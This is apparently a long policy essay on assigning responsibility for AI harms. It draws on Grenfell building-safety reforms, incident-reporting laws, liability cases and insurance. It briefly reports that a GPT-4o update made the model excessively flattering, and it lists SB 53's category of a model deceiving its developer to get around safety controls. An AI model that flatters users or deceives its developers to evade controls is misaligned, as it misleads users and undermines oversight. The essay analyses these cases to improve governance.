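The software firm integrating the model needs to know how often the model misses danger, what it does badly and when the developer will change it. None of this would help a rival copy the model. It might embarrass the developer, but that is a poor reason to keep it secret. Developers will object that a full record would reveal how they build their models. Some of it would, including the details of training data and methods, but the firm can do without most of those.

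Access can depend on a person's role, as Hackitt proposed for buildings. The public could see a summary, integrators could see test results under a confidentiality agreement, and only investigators could examine the model. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection.

Privacy is harder to handle, because the most useful logs are often the most sensitive. Tenants tell a repairs assistant when they will be out, and Tessa's users wrote about hurting themselves. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. These protections are sensible, but people were still disputing Tessa's snack advice months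 later, when a 30-day log would have been gone.

The researchers recommend keeping complete logs for a limited time, and for longer if someone reports an incident or the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. The repairs assistant could keep each message until an electrician has finished the job and some months have passed without a complaint. After that, the landlord needs only the totals. An operator that chooses to store nothing should have to accept that it cannot later prove what its system did.

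### Silent updates, and why a parts list is not enough

An integrator can record only the changes it knows about. Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which solves the problem until the developer retires that version. Some changes may also happen outside the model, such as in a filter the developer runs in front of it. A law could require advance notice of both retirements and changes outside the model, but an integrator should not rely on that alone.

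The software firm can also check for changes itself. Suppose it sends the same 200 test messages through the assistant every night, and the assistant normally has a 95% chance of sorting each one correctly. The assistant will get about 190 right on an average night. By chance alone, it would get 180 or fewer right on only about 3 nights in 1,000, so a score that low is good evidence that something has changed, even if nobody announced it. The firm can then stop relying on the assistant and ask the developer what happened. A small decline would take longer to notice, and the test cannot detect a change that affects only messages unlike those 200.

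Even a complete list of parts and changes would not show how an AI system will behave. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed. Ezell and colleagues quote its explanation that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. An engineer who knows which panels and insulation are on a wall can look up a fire test of that combination or run one. Most combinations of model, instructions and tools have not been tested, and every change by a supplier creates more.

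The record for an AI system should therefore give more space to tests of the whole product than to its components. Each result should carry the date and the exact versions tested, because it may not hold for later versions. The list of parts is still worth keeping, because when the nightly score falls, the software firm can use it to see what changed and whom to call.

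## Reporting, competence and enforcement that the remedies depend on

All three remedies depend on people reporting problems to somebody who can act on them. A software firm's staff, for example, still have to report a fall in the nightly test score. Hackitt warned that the remedies would fail without the rest of her package. Four of the supporting changes matter most for AI: a system for reporting dangers, proof of competence, an independent regulator with real penalties, and a way for residents to report safety concerns.

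### Reporting dangers in a building

In 2018 Hackitt found no coherent system for reporting safety problems during construction or after people moved in, and no specific protection for anyone who raised a concern. Her 2025 evidence to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee suggests that much had gone unreported. People who had known the system was broken told her, "We didn't think it would ever result in anything this bad." Some of those who thought speaking up was not their job called themselves engineers, which shocked Hackitt because engineers sign up to a code of conduct. The AI engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed had a similar attitude to harm outside their own teams.

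Hackitt's model for reporting was aviation, where senior staff must report accidents and near misses to the Civil Aviation Authority. Nobody is blamed for a report, but failing to make one carries penalties. Structural engineers already had a confidential, voluntary scheme called CROSS. It received a steady flow of reports but relied on a skilled professional to recognise each problem. Hackitt also saw little evidence that anyone analysed the reports for patterns.

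England now has both kinds of system. Under the government's guidance, *Submitting mandatory occurrence notices and reports*, the principal designer and principal contractor must report dangers to the Building Safety Regulator during building work on a high-rise, and the accountable persons must do so once people live there. They must report any fire or structural problem that could kill or seriously injure a significant number of people, even if nothing has happened yet. They must send a notice as soon as possible and a full report within 10 days. With one narrow exception, they must report a problem even if they fix it at once. Failing to report without a reasonable excuse is a crime.

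To prevent diffused responsibility, one rule lets a duty-holder who knows that somebody else has reported a problem skip reporting it again, but says they should get a copy of the report as proof. At Grenfell, Artelia assumed that Rydon would deal with the fire strategy, and a rule like this would have made someone check whether Rydon had done so.

According to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Mandatory Occurrence Reporting*, mandatory reports should also help the regulator judge whether a danger in one building affects others. The Building Safety Regulator (2025) appointed CROSS-UK to run a voluntary reporting system for less serious concerns.

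Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of this works. The Building Safety Regulator listed mandatory occurrence reporting among the common problems in applications to start building, so some firms evidently had not planned for it properly. Reporting is free, but the regulator charges for investigations, which gives firms a reason to decide that a problem is not serious enough to report.

Hackitt also wanted the regulator to be one of the bodies to which workers can report under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, which protects them from dismissal or unfair treatment. That would help an employee, but not a small subcontractor afraid of losing its next contract.

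### A shortage of competent people

Since 2023, clients in England have had to take reasonable steps to check that the firms they appoint are competent, and designers and builders must not take on work beyond their skills. Studio E would have struggled to meet that standard at Grenfell. Building inspectors must also prove their competence and register with the regulator.

Too few people can meet the competence requirements for building inspectors. After the Grenfell inquiry, the government set up the Building Control Independent Panel, chaired by Hackitt. The panel (2026) reported that England was about 2,000 inspectors short and that another 1,500 would probably retire by 2035. Councils lose newly trained inspectors to private firms that pay more. The panel also worried that the new registration system relied too much on exams and could drive out experienced inspectors, so a rule meant to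 raise competence may reduce the number of competent inspectors.

Firms have the same problem. Hackitt told the Lords committee that the industry had written a full set of competence standards but had been slow to take up the training, even after seven years of discussion. She called this a "competence crisis". She counts being willing to speak up when someone else's work is wrong as part of competence, and that is much harder to test than technical knowledge.

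### Inspectors whom builders could choose

Before the Building Safety Act, a developer building a tower could choose whether the council or a private inspector checked it. Hackitt thought this was unique in British regulation, since a car manufacturer or chemical plant has no such choice. Competition had improved the service, but it gave inspectors a reason to ask for little and to avoid punishing a regular customer. Private inspectors could not take enforcement action themselves and had to hand the case to a council that had not been involved in the project.

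The Act ended builders' choice of regulator for higher-risk buildings but left it in place for most other work. The Building Control Independent Panel wants to end it there too, because nobody designing a system from scratch would include it. The Panel heard evidence that some private firms had taken on work too cheaply and inspected it too little. When such a firm closes, the council has to take over its projects.

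Ending the choice of inspector would not have made the inspection at Grenfell independent, because the surveyor worked for Kensington and Chelsea Council, which was also paying for the refurbishment. The panel regards this as a conflict of interest too and proposes new inspection bodies separate from the councils.

An independent inspector also needs penalties that builders take seriously. Hackitt cited research showing that formal enforcement cases had fallen by about 75% in ten years. Nobody could prosecute a builder more than two years after the work was finished. The Building Safety Act introduced notices that order a builder to correct work or stop it, and ignoring one can lead to two years in prison.

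The panel found in 2026 that enforcement was still rare. Only councils can issue these notices for ordinary buildings, and many lack the money or legal support to do so. Private inspectors must first hand the project over to the council, and the panel heard that some delay this to keep a client happy. High-rise buildings have their own regulator, so the finding does not apply directly to them, but it shows that a severe penalty has little effect if nobody is ready to impose it.

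### What residents can and cannot see

Residents had raised safety concerns before the Grenfell fire. In November 2016 the Grenfell Action Group, a residents' group, warned on its blog that only a catastrophe would expose the tenant management organisation's failings. Hackitt found that landlords and builders often ignored residents, and she wanted residents to be able to take concerns to an independent body without risk to themselves.

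Under the Building Safety Act, the principal accountable person must have a plan for involving residents and a procedure for handling their complaints. Residents can take unresolved complaints to the regulator, and they must also be able to use the system for reporting dangerous occurrences. Hackitt told the Lords committee that all existing high-rise residential buildings were now registered, so residents should at least be able to find out who is responsible for their building.

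Residents are the first to notice a fire door that does not close or a blocked staircase. They could not have known what the insulation behind Grenfell's panels was made of, so their warnings can add to an inspector's work but not replace it.

### What AI companies must report

AI law has begun to require incident reports, but mostly after serious harm and mostly from developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, so a near miss does not count. The provider of a high-risk system has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious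 incidents.

The Act has a separate reporting duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet it.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
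- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

The last kind requires no harm, so it is the closest these laws come to near-miss reporting. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

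| Rule or agreement | Whom it covers | What it requires | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, while deployers must pass on what they find | Reports of serious incidents | Everyone behind a product that is not high-risk |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Developers | Reports of serious incidents | Integrators and operators |
| California and New York laws | Frontier developers | Reports of critical safety incidents | Integrators and operators |
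| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | All other companies |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, voluntarily | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | All others, including Google and Meta |

Neither Tessa nor PocketOS would clearly have triggered a report under any of these laws. Nobody is known to have suffered serious physical harm in either case, and Railway recovered the PocketOS data. Yet both incidents could have been useful warnings to other companies.

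Self-driving cars are an exception. Since 2021 the US road-safety agency NHTSA has required the companies that make and operate them to report crashes. Cruise's reports omitted that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. So a reporting duty can cover operators, and a regulator can punish a misleading report.

Penalties for AI developers vary widely. California can fine a large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up to $1 million for each violation. One fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

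California also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but mainly those whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. An engineer worried about a new chatbot feature at a firm like Cass would have to rely on general employment law. Robbie Miller at Uber might also have benefited from a protected way to raise concerns with an outside body.

### Auditors hired by the companies they audit

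On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

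The companies have since accepted deadlines. They must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to check against. Board reviews are also due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

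These steps are useful. Uber's self-driving division lacked an internal safety team in 2018, and an auditor can ask questions that employees are afraid to ask. But each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, which is close to the arrangement Hackitt wanted to end in building. The pressure to go easy on a client could be greater in AI, because the accord creates only six clients and an auditor that loses one over a critical report may have trouble replacing it.

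Financial auditing partly answers this objection. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law restricts who may do the work, an outside body can punish a bad audit, and investors can sue. AI has no comparable register of qualified auditors. A government could move the accord closer to that model by approving a list of auditors and assigning one to each company. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. If it does, that would be the time to introduce this system.

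Auditors will also need expertise beyond machine learning. Someone who understood language models but not eating disorders could easily have approved Tessa's new feature, because its diet advice was ordinary. The EU AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but neither the American laws nor the accord's published aims cover the competence of integrators or operators.

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Its promise to share alerts about serious incidents is still the part of these agreements closest to Hackitt's idea of reporting,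 since an alert could warn companies that have not yet had the problem, although a developer can share only what it has heard about.

### Why a warning may stop at one operator

Suppose 500 landlords use repairs assistants built on the same model, and each landlord receives 2,000 messages a year. Once in every 10,000 messages, the model marks a dangerous fault as "routine". That makes about 100 dangerous mistakes a year. If they fall at random, about 409 landlords will have none, 82 will have one and only nine will have more than one. Nearly every landlord who notices a mistake will therefore have good reason to think it was a one-off.

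The warning then has to pass through several companies. A landlord may correct the booking and tell nobody. If the landlord does complain, the software firm may add a line to its instructions, which solves the problem for its own customers but leaves the model unchanged. The software firm usually has no legal duty to tell the developer, and it gains nothing by helping rival firms. Even if the developer hears of the fault, it may treat the fault as one customer's problem. Losing the warning matters a great deal because the developer could have corrected the model for everyone at once.

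Sidhu and colleagues describe how signs of an incident may be split among developers, cloud companies and the firms that build products, so that none of them can see all the signs. Other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for this. There is also no agreement on whether one fault that appears in many products counts as one incident or many. A regulator with reports about two products might not realise that they share a model unless the reporting form has a field for the model. The European Commission's draft form identifies the product by details such as its serial number and software version.

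Automatic monitoring by the developer would catch only some faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. In the repairs example, the developer's monitors would record a calm message and a plausible answer, and only the tenant would know that the socket was still smoking.

A tenant who gets a bad answer from an AI product about a burning smell in her kitchen has few places to report it. People in the EU can complain to a national authority if they think a company has broken the AI Act, but a bad answer from a product that is not high-risk may not break it. Anyone can submit a case to a public incident database, but she is unlikely to do so. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the two main databases relied on volunteers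 and offered no incentive to report. In data from May 2024, seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of the incidents in one of them.

The obvious remedy is to make operators and integrators report near misses too. This could be a heavy burden, because language models make small mistakes all day, and a regulator that received a report of every one would learn very little. Sidhu and colleagues note this burden, but also that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. The building rule suggests a reasonable limit, because the only near misses it covers are those that could have killed or badly injured people. It would need some adjusting for AI, because it applies only to dangers to a significant number of people, and each of the 100 mistakes might endanger a single household.

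### Which remedies would fail

Gateways depend most on these supports. Approval is unreliable if the examiner is not competent or wants to keep the applicant as a customer. Cruise's permits, for example, relied largely on the company's own statements. A law that let AI developers choose who approved their models would have the same weakness, and integrators might rely on the approval instead of running their own tests.

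Naming duty-holders would work better, because even without a strong regulator, everyone else would know which company or manager to ask. But Rydon had a clear duty at Grenfell and neglected it for years without consequences, and a manager can act only on the information other people pass on.

Records need the least support because a firm can use its own change log to find its own faults. But each record is useful for only one product if there is no reporting, and it can become as unreliable as the Nimrod safety case if nobody independent checks it occasionally.

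Two of the things the remedies depend on, penalties and outside auditing, are beginning to exist for AI, but only for the largest developers. The most serious gap is in reporting by integrators and operators, who see most of the near misses. A law could fill that gap fairly quickly. Competence will take longer, since the building industry still lacks enough people who meet its agreed standards, despite years of warning.

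## Liability, contracts and insurance as other ways to fix responsibility

Duty-holders, gateways and records all need rules, and people to enforce them, before any harm occurs. The main rival approach is to make companies pay after harm occurs. Its supporters expect that companies will work out among themselves who should prevent what if they know they may have to pay.

### The case for paying afterwards

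A regulator has to learn about language models, tenants and electricians to decide in advance how a repairs assistant should handle electrical faults. The companies involved already know more, but each knows a different part. Having to compensate an injured tenant would give them a reason to combine what they know. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law makes liable. For example, if the landlord is liable but the developer can fix the fault for a tenth of the cost, the landlord will pay the developer to fix it.

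Nobody has to wait for approval under this system, whereas Gateway 2 has delayed good designs along with bad ones. Courts deal only with products that have caused harm, and they can deal with uses that no regulator thought of. The system's weakness is that it relies on companies being able to bargain easily, and companies that do not know of each other cannot bargain at all.

Fault liability is one of the two main ways the law can make companies pay for harm. Under it, a company pays only if it did not take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of carelessness, which is whether a company skipped a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a company would be careless to skip a £60,000 check that would prevent an expected £200,000 of harm.

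When several companies are involved, fault liability gives each one less to gain from leaving the work to others, because a company that does its part pays nothing and those that fail to do theirs pay all the damages. But a court then has to decide what each company's part was, and judges have few AI cases to guide them. A law that stated each party's duty would give them a standard to apply.

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, which helps a great deal when the company holds all the evidence. Because it pays either way, the company also has to judge for itself how much care is worthwhile.

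### When one of three companies cannot pay

Suppose the tenant's socket catches fire after the assistant marks her message "routine", and the fire does £900,000 of damage to her and her neighbours. A court finds the developer 20% responsible, the software firm 50% and the landlord 30%, but the software firm is insolvent.

| Rule | Developer pays | Software firm pays | Landlord pays | Victims receive |
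|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | £180,000 | Nothing | £270,000 | £450,000 |
| Joint and several liability | £360,000 | Nothing | £540,000 | £900,000 |
| Everything falls on the software firm, without insurance | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Everything falls on the software firm, with compulsory insurance | Nothing | £900,000, through its insurer | Nothing | £900,000 |

Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so the victims lose the half that the software firm owed. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole £900,000 from either solvent company, which can then recover part of it from the other. The table shows the result if those two split the software firm's £450,000 in proportion to their own shares.

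The developer then pays twice its share. This is defensible because the developer took on the software firm as a customer and could have asked for proof of insurance, whereas the tenant never chose the firm. A stronger objection than unfairness is that some developers would refuse small customers, and victims would go after the richest company however small its share of the blame.

The last two rows show "channelling", in which the law puts all liability on one party. Under the international nuclear conventions, for example, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for almost any accident there, whoever caused it, and victims generally cannot sue the suppliers. The operator must have insurance or other funds up to a set amount, which is usually also the limit of its liability. This arrangement began in the 1950s, when suppliers were unwilling to build reactors without protection from ruinous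 claims.

Channelling makes it clear to victims whom to sue and avoids the cost of several insurance policies against the same accident. But it also removes most of the suppliers' financial reason to make their parts safe, and nuclear law relies on strict licensing to make up for this. Channelling is therefore a poor argument for replacing prior approval with liability. If the law made the landlord solely liable in the same way, the developer could ignore its model's errors.

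Britain found a compromise for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. Components include digital services that a product needs to work, so a model that the developer hosts should count. The software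 firm and the developer could therefore be jointly and severally liable to the tenant. The landlord would count as a manufacturer only if, for example, it put its own name on the assistant.

Several of the rules deal with companies that blame one another. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer is also liable. If the victim cannot find any responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor, which becomes liable itself unless it names such a company or its own supplier within a month. The three-year limit for starting a claim begins only when she could reasonably have known both what went wrong and who was liable. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

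The victim still has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm. But if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, courts must presume that its product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so safety duties set in advance make compensation easier to win.

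The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was for business use, or a job applicant wrongly rejected by software. A component maker can escape liability if the fault lay in the design of the finished product, and any company can if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI companies will probably often use the second defence, because even a developer cannot fully predict what its model will do.

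In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases where the victim has to prove fault. It would have allowed courts to presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Claims outside the product rules, such as most discrimination claims, therefore still depend on each country's law.

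### English law without a special rule

England's strict liability for defective products probably does not cover an AI system that is purely software, according to a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists. The Taskforce published the statement in July 2026, after consulting on a draft in January. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review the gap.

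A victim who has no contract with the company would mainly have to sue for negligence, the usual English form of fault liability. The Taskforce thinks a careless user of AI is likely to be liable, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model is generally unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough. But Pinsent Masons says a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. In the repairs example, the landlord and the software firm would face a greater risk of liability than the model's developer.

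The final statement has two additions that help when many parties are involved. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that courts sometimes accept that a company "materially contributed" to a harm, even if its breach was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. Suppose the software firm's program cut off part of the tenant's message and the developer's model misread the rest. The tenant might win claims against both without proving which fault mattered more.

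The law also imposes some duties that an organisation cannot hand to someone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) discusses an example in which an NHS trust is liable for a defect in a developer's tool and then seeks a contribution from the developer. This gives the patient one obvious defendant and leaves the trust to argue with its supplier.

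The Taskforce concludes that English law already has the tools to deal with harm from AI. But an Ada Lovelace Institute study found "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. The head of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said proving what caused such harm needs to be easier (CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026)).

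The two sides are partly answering different questions. A judge could probably find someone liable for the tenant's fire under existing law, but a person who has lost £500 will rarely pay experts to examine a language model. The Taskforce's statement is not binding, very few AI cases have reached the English courts to test it, and part of the Taskforce's job is to promote the use of English law.

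### Three American lawsuits

The United States has more cases. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and others on the basis of race, age and disability. Workday argues that it is only a vendor and that its customers choose whom to hire.

In July 2024 the judge let part of the case continue. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, she reasoned that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party, and that the third party can also be liable as the employer's agent. This helps prevent diffused responsibility, because delegating the work adds a responsible party without releasing the first one.

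In May 2025 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join together in a collective claim. She held that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Claims under California law survived in June 2026, and in July she refused Workday permission for an early appeal (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

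More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for much larger ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. In their statements, the applicants describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

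These are Workday's arguments, and the judge will hear them on 9 March 2027. The last one is serious, because people cannot show that software harmed them if they do not know whether an employer used it. But if the judge accepts that each job needs its own trial, ordinary applicants would find it almost impossible to sue a supply chain with enough customers.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had heavily used Character Technologies' chatbot app, and Google had hired back the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other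 families, so the court will not rule in this case on how far liability extends up the supply chain.

The third case went to a jury. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

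The jury put the losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million because Florida generally uses several liability. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

After Uber's crash in Tempe, the criminal courts dealt only with the person at the wheel. The jury in the Tesla case blamed the driver more than the company but still made the company pay for its share. An expert strengthened the case against Tesla by recovering crash data that the company had said it could not find. The result therefore also depended on a kind of record that many AI products do not keep.

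### How contracts move the loss

A court decides who pays the victim, but contracts between the companies often determine who ultimately bears the cost. English law leaves companies largely free to agree this among themselves. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) describes warranties, indemnities and limits on liability as the usual tools. A warranty is a promise about the product, and an indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses.

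Besides disclaiming liability for the results, developers' standard terms typically limit what a customer can recover, often to the amount it paid over the previous year. If the software firm paid the developer £20,000 that year and has to compensate the tenant and her neighbours, it can recover at most £20,000 of the £900,000, or about 2%, even if the fault lay entirely in the model.

Several large developers promise to cover business customers who are sued for copyright infringement. Developers understand that risk well, but covering it doesn't help a tenant whose flat has burned. For most other claims about the customer's product, the customer promises to protect the developer instead.

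Usage policies also move risk. A developer may forbid customers to use its model for urgent safety decisions without human review. If the landlord's staff stop checking messages, the developer can say the customer broke the rules. Such a policy is useful if the developer explains the danger and looks for breaches. If the developer does neither, the policy mainly gives it a defence.

The main difficulty with expecting companies to divide the work sensibly is that they divide it according to bargaining power, which large buyers have and small firms lack. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* advises banks and insurers to consider demanding stronger liability terms from suppliers that use AI.

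The new Directive stops companies from using a contract to reduce what they owe an injured person, but they can still decide among themselves who finally pays. It even allows a manufacturer to give up its right to recover money from a small supplier of defective software. This protects start-ups but leaves them with less to lose from their own mistakes.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could make liability work much better. An insurer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to ask how a company tests its product and to charge careless companies more. Insurance could also guarantee that there is money to pay for the harm. But many insurers have become cautious about covering AI.

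In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for some kinds of professional and management cover. Other insurers offer cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI products that perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. Such a policy could cover the repairs assistant if a model update made it much less accurate.

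Insurers face a particular problem when many customers use one model. Suppose an insurer sells £1 million of cover to each of 500 landlords, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. The insurer expects to pay £5 million a year. If the claims are independent, its annual payout will exceed £15 million less than once in 10,000 years. If instead one bad update, with the same 1% chance, makes all 500 landlords' assistants fail together, the average payout is still £5 million a year, but the insurer will owe £500 million in the year it happens. An insurer could reasonably refuse that risk even if every landlord is careful.

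Something similar happened in building after Grenfell. Many insurers stopped covering architects and engineers for fire-safety claims, or charged them far more, just when people most needed to make such claims. These policies usually cover claims made during the year, whenever the work was done, so a new exclusion could leave a firm without cover for a tower it had designed ten years earlier. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies to check that their cover matches the wider range of liable parties under the EU's new rules.

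### Longer claims and associated companies in building

In the Building Safety Act 2022, Parliament used liability as well as duties set in advance. A 1972 law requires people who build or design homes to make them fit to live in. Claims normally had to start within six years of completion, and often nobody had looked behind the cladding by then. The 2022 Act extended the limit to 15 years for new work and 30 years for homes already completed.

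Property developers often create a separate company for each project, then close it or leave it without assets when they have sold the flats. The Act lets the High Court make a building liability order, which extends the company's liability to others in the same group. The Act also lets a tribunal order associated companies to contribute to repairs if it thinks this is fair, without finding them at fault. In 2024 a tribunal ordered companies linked to the development of the former Olympic village in east London to pay about £18 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2025.

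These powers have a drawback. Property lawyers warned in 2026 that the Act had made old liabilities harder to isolate, adding to the insolvency risk for builders already struggling with thin margins, late payments and rising costs, according to Law360's *Building Safety Act Raises Construction Biz Insolvency Risk*. A builder that becomes insolvent because of one old tower cannot repair its others. But without these orders, leaseholders and taxpayers would have paid more of the bill, even though they had even less to do with choosing the cladding.

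The government introduced another bill in October 2026 to speed up repairs, with criminal penalties for people who obstruct them (Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*). It would also help owners recover costs from other parties. Lawyers told Law360 that some of the biggest practical causes of delay would remain (*Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist*). More than nine years after the fire, the right to recover money has not been enough to get every dangerous wall replaced.

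Orders against associated companies would suit AI well, since a large developer could otherwise avoid liability by selling its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with no assets. Very long claim periods would be less useful, because while cladding stays on the wall as evidence for decades, an AI company may have deleted its logs after a month.

### Where liability works and where it fails

Liability is better than prior approval at dealing with unforeseen uses. No regulator could have approved every arrangement like the one between PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, but a court can examine one afterwards and ask which company could most easily have prevented the loss. Liability also reaches thousands of small operators that no inspector will visit. A landlord who knows that a tenant could sue has some reason to check the AI assistant's work.

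The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability fails mainly when companies can escape a lawsuit or cannot pay. Both problems can be large for AI. If only one in four victims in the earlier example could prove the cause, the company's expected cost would fall from £200,000 to £50,000, less than the £60,000 price of the check. Fault liability also requires that the harm be foreseeable. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, will not be foreseeable unless people can explain how the system works.

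Punitive damages can make up for harm that never leads to a lawsuit, since a company that pays only one time in four would need to pay four times as much. They don't help if the company can't pay them. A firm with assets of £500,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from a 2% yearly chance of causing £10 million of harm is only £10,000 a year. It would skip the check even if every victim could prove their case.

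Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, because the insurer would charge at least £200,000 a year for full cover without the check and much less with it. The insurer would need a record to confirm that the firm made the check. But few insurers would offer unlimited cover, particularly for failures that could affect all their customers at once.

Some harm is also beyond compensation. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensating people from stopping a harm, correcting it and preventing it. Liability directly provides only the compensation, and whether it achieves the other three depends on how much companies fear having to pay. Elaine Herzberg's family received a settlement from Uber, and Megan Garcia agreed to a settlement over her son's death. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the losses could be many times what its developer is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit would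 be far too weak a reason to take care.
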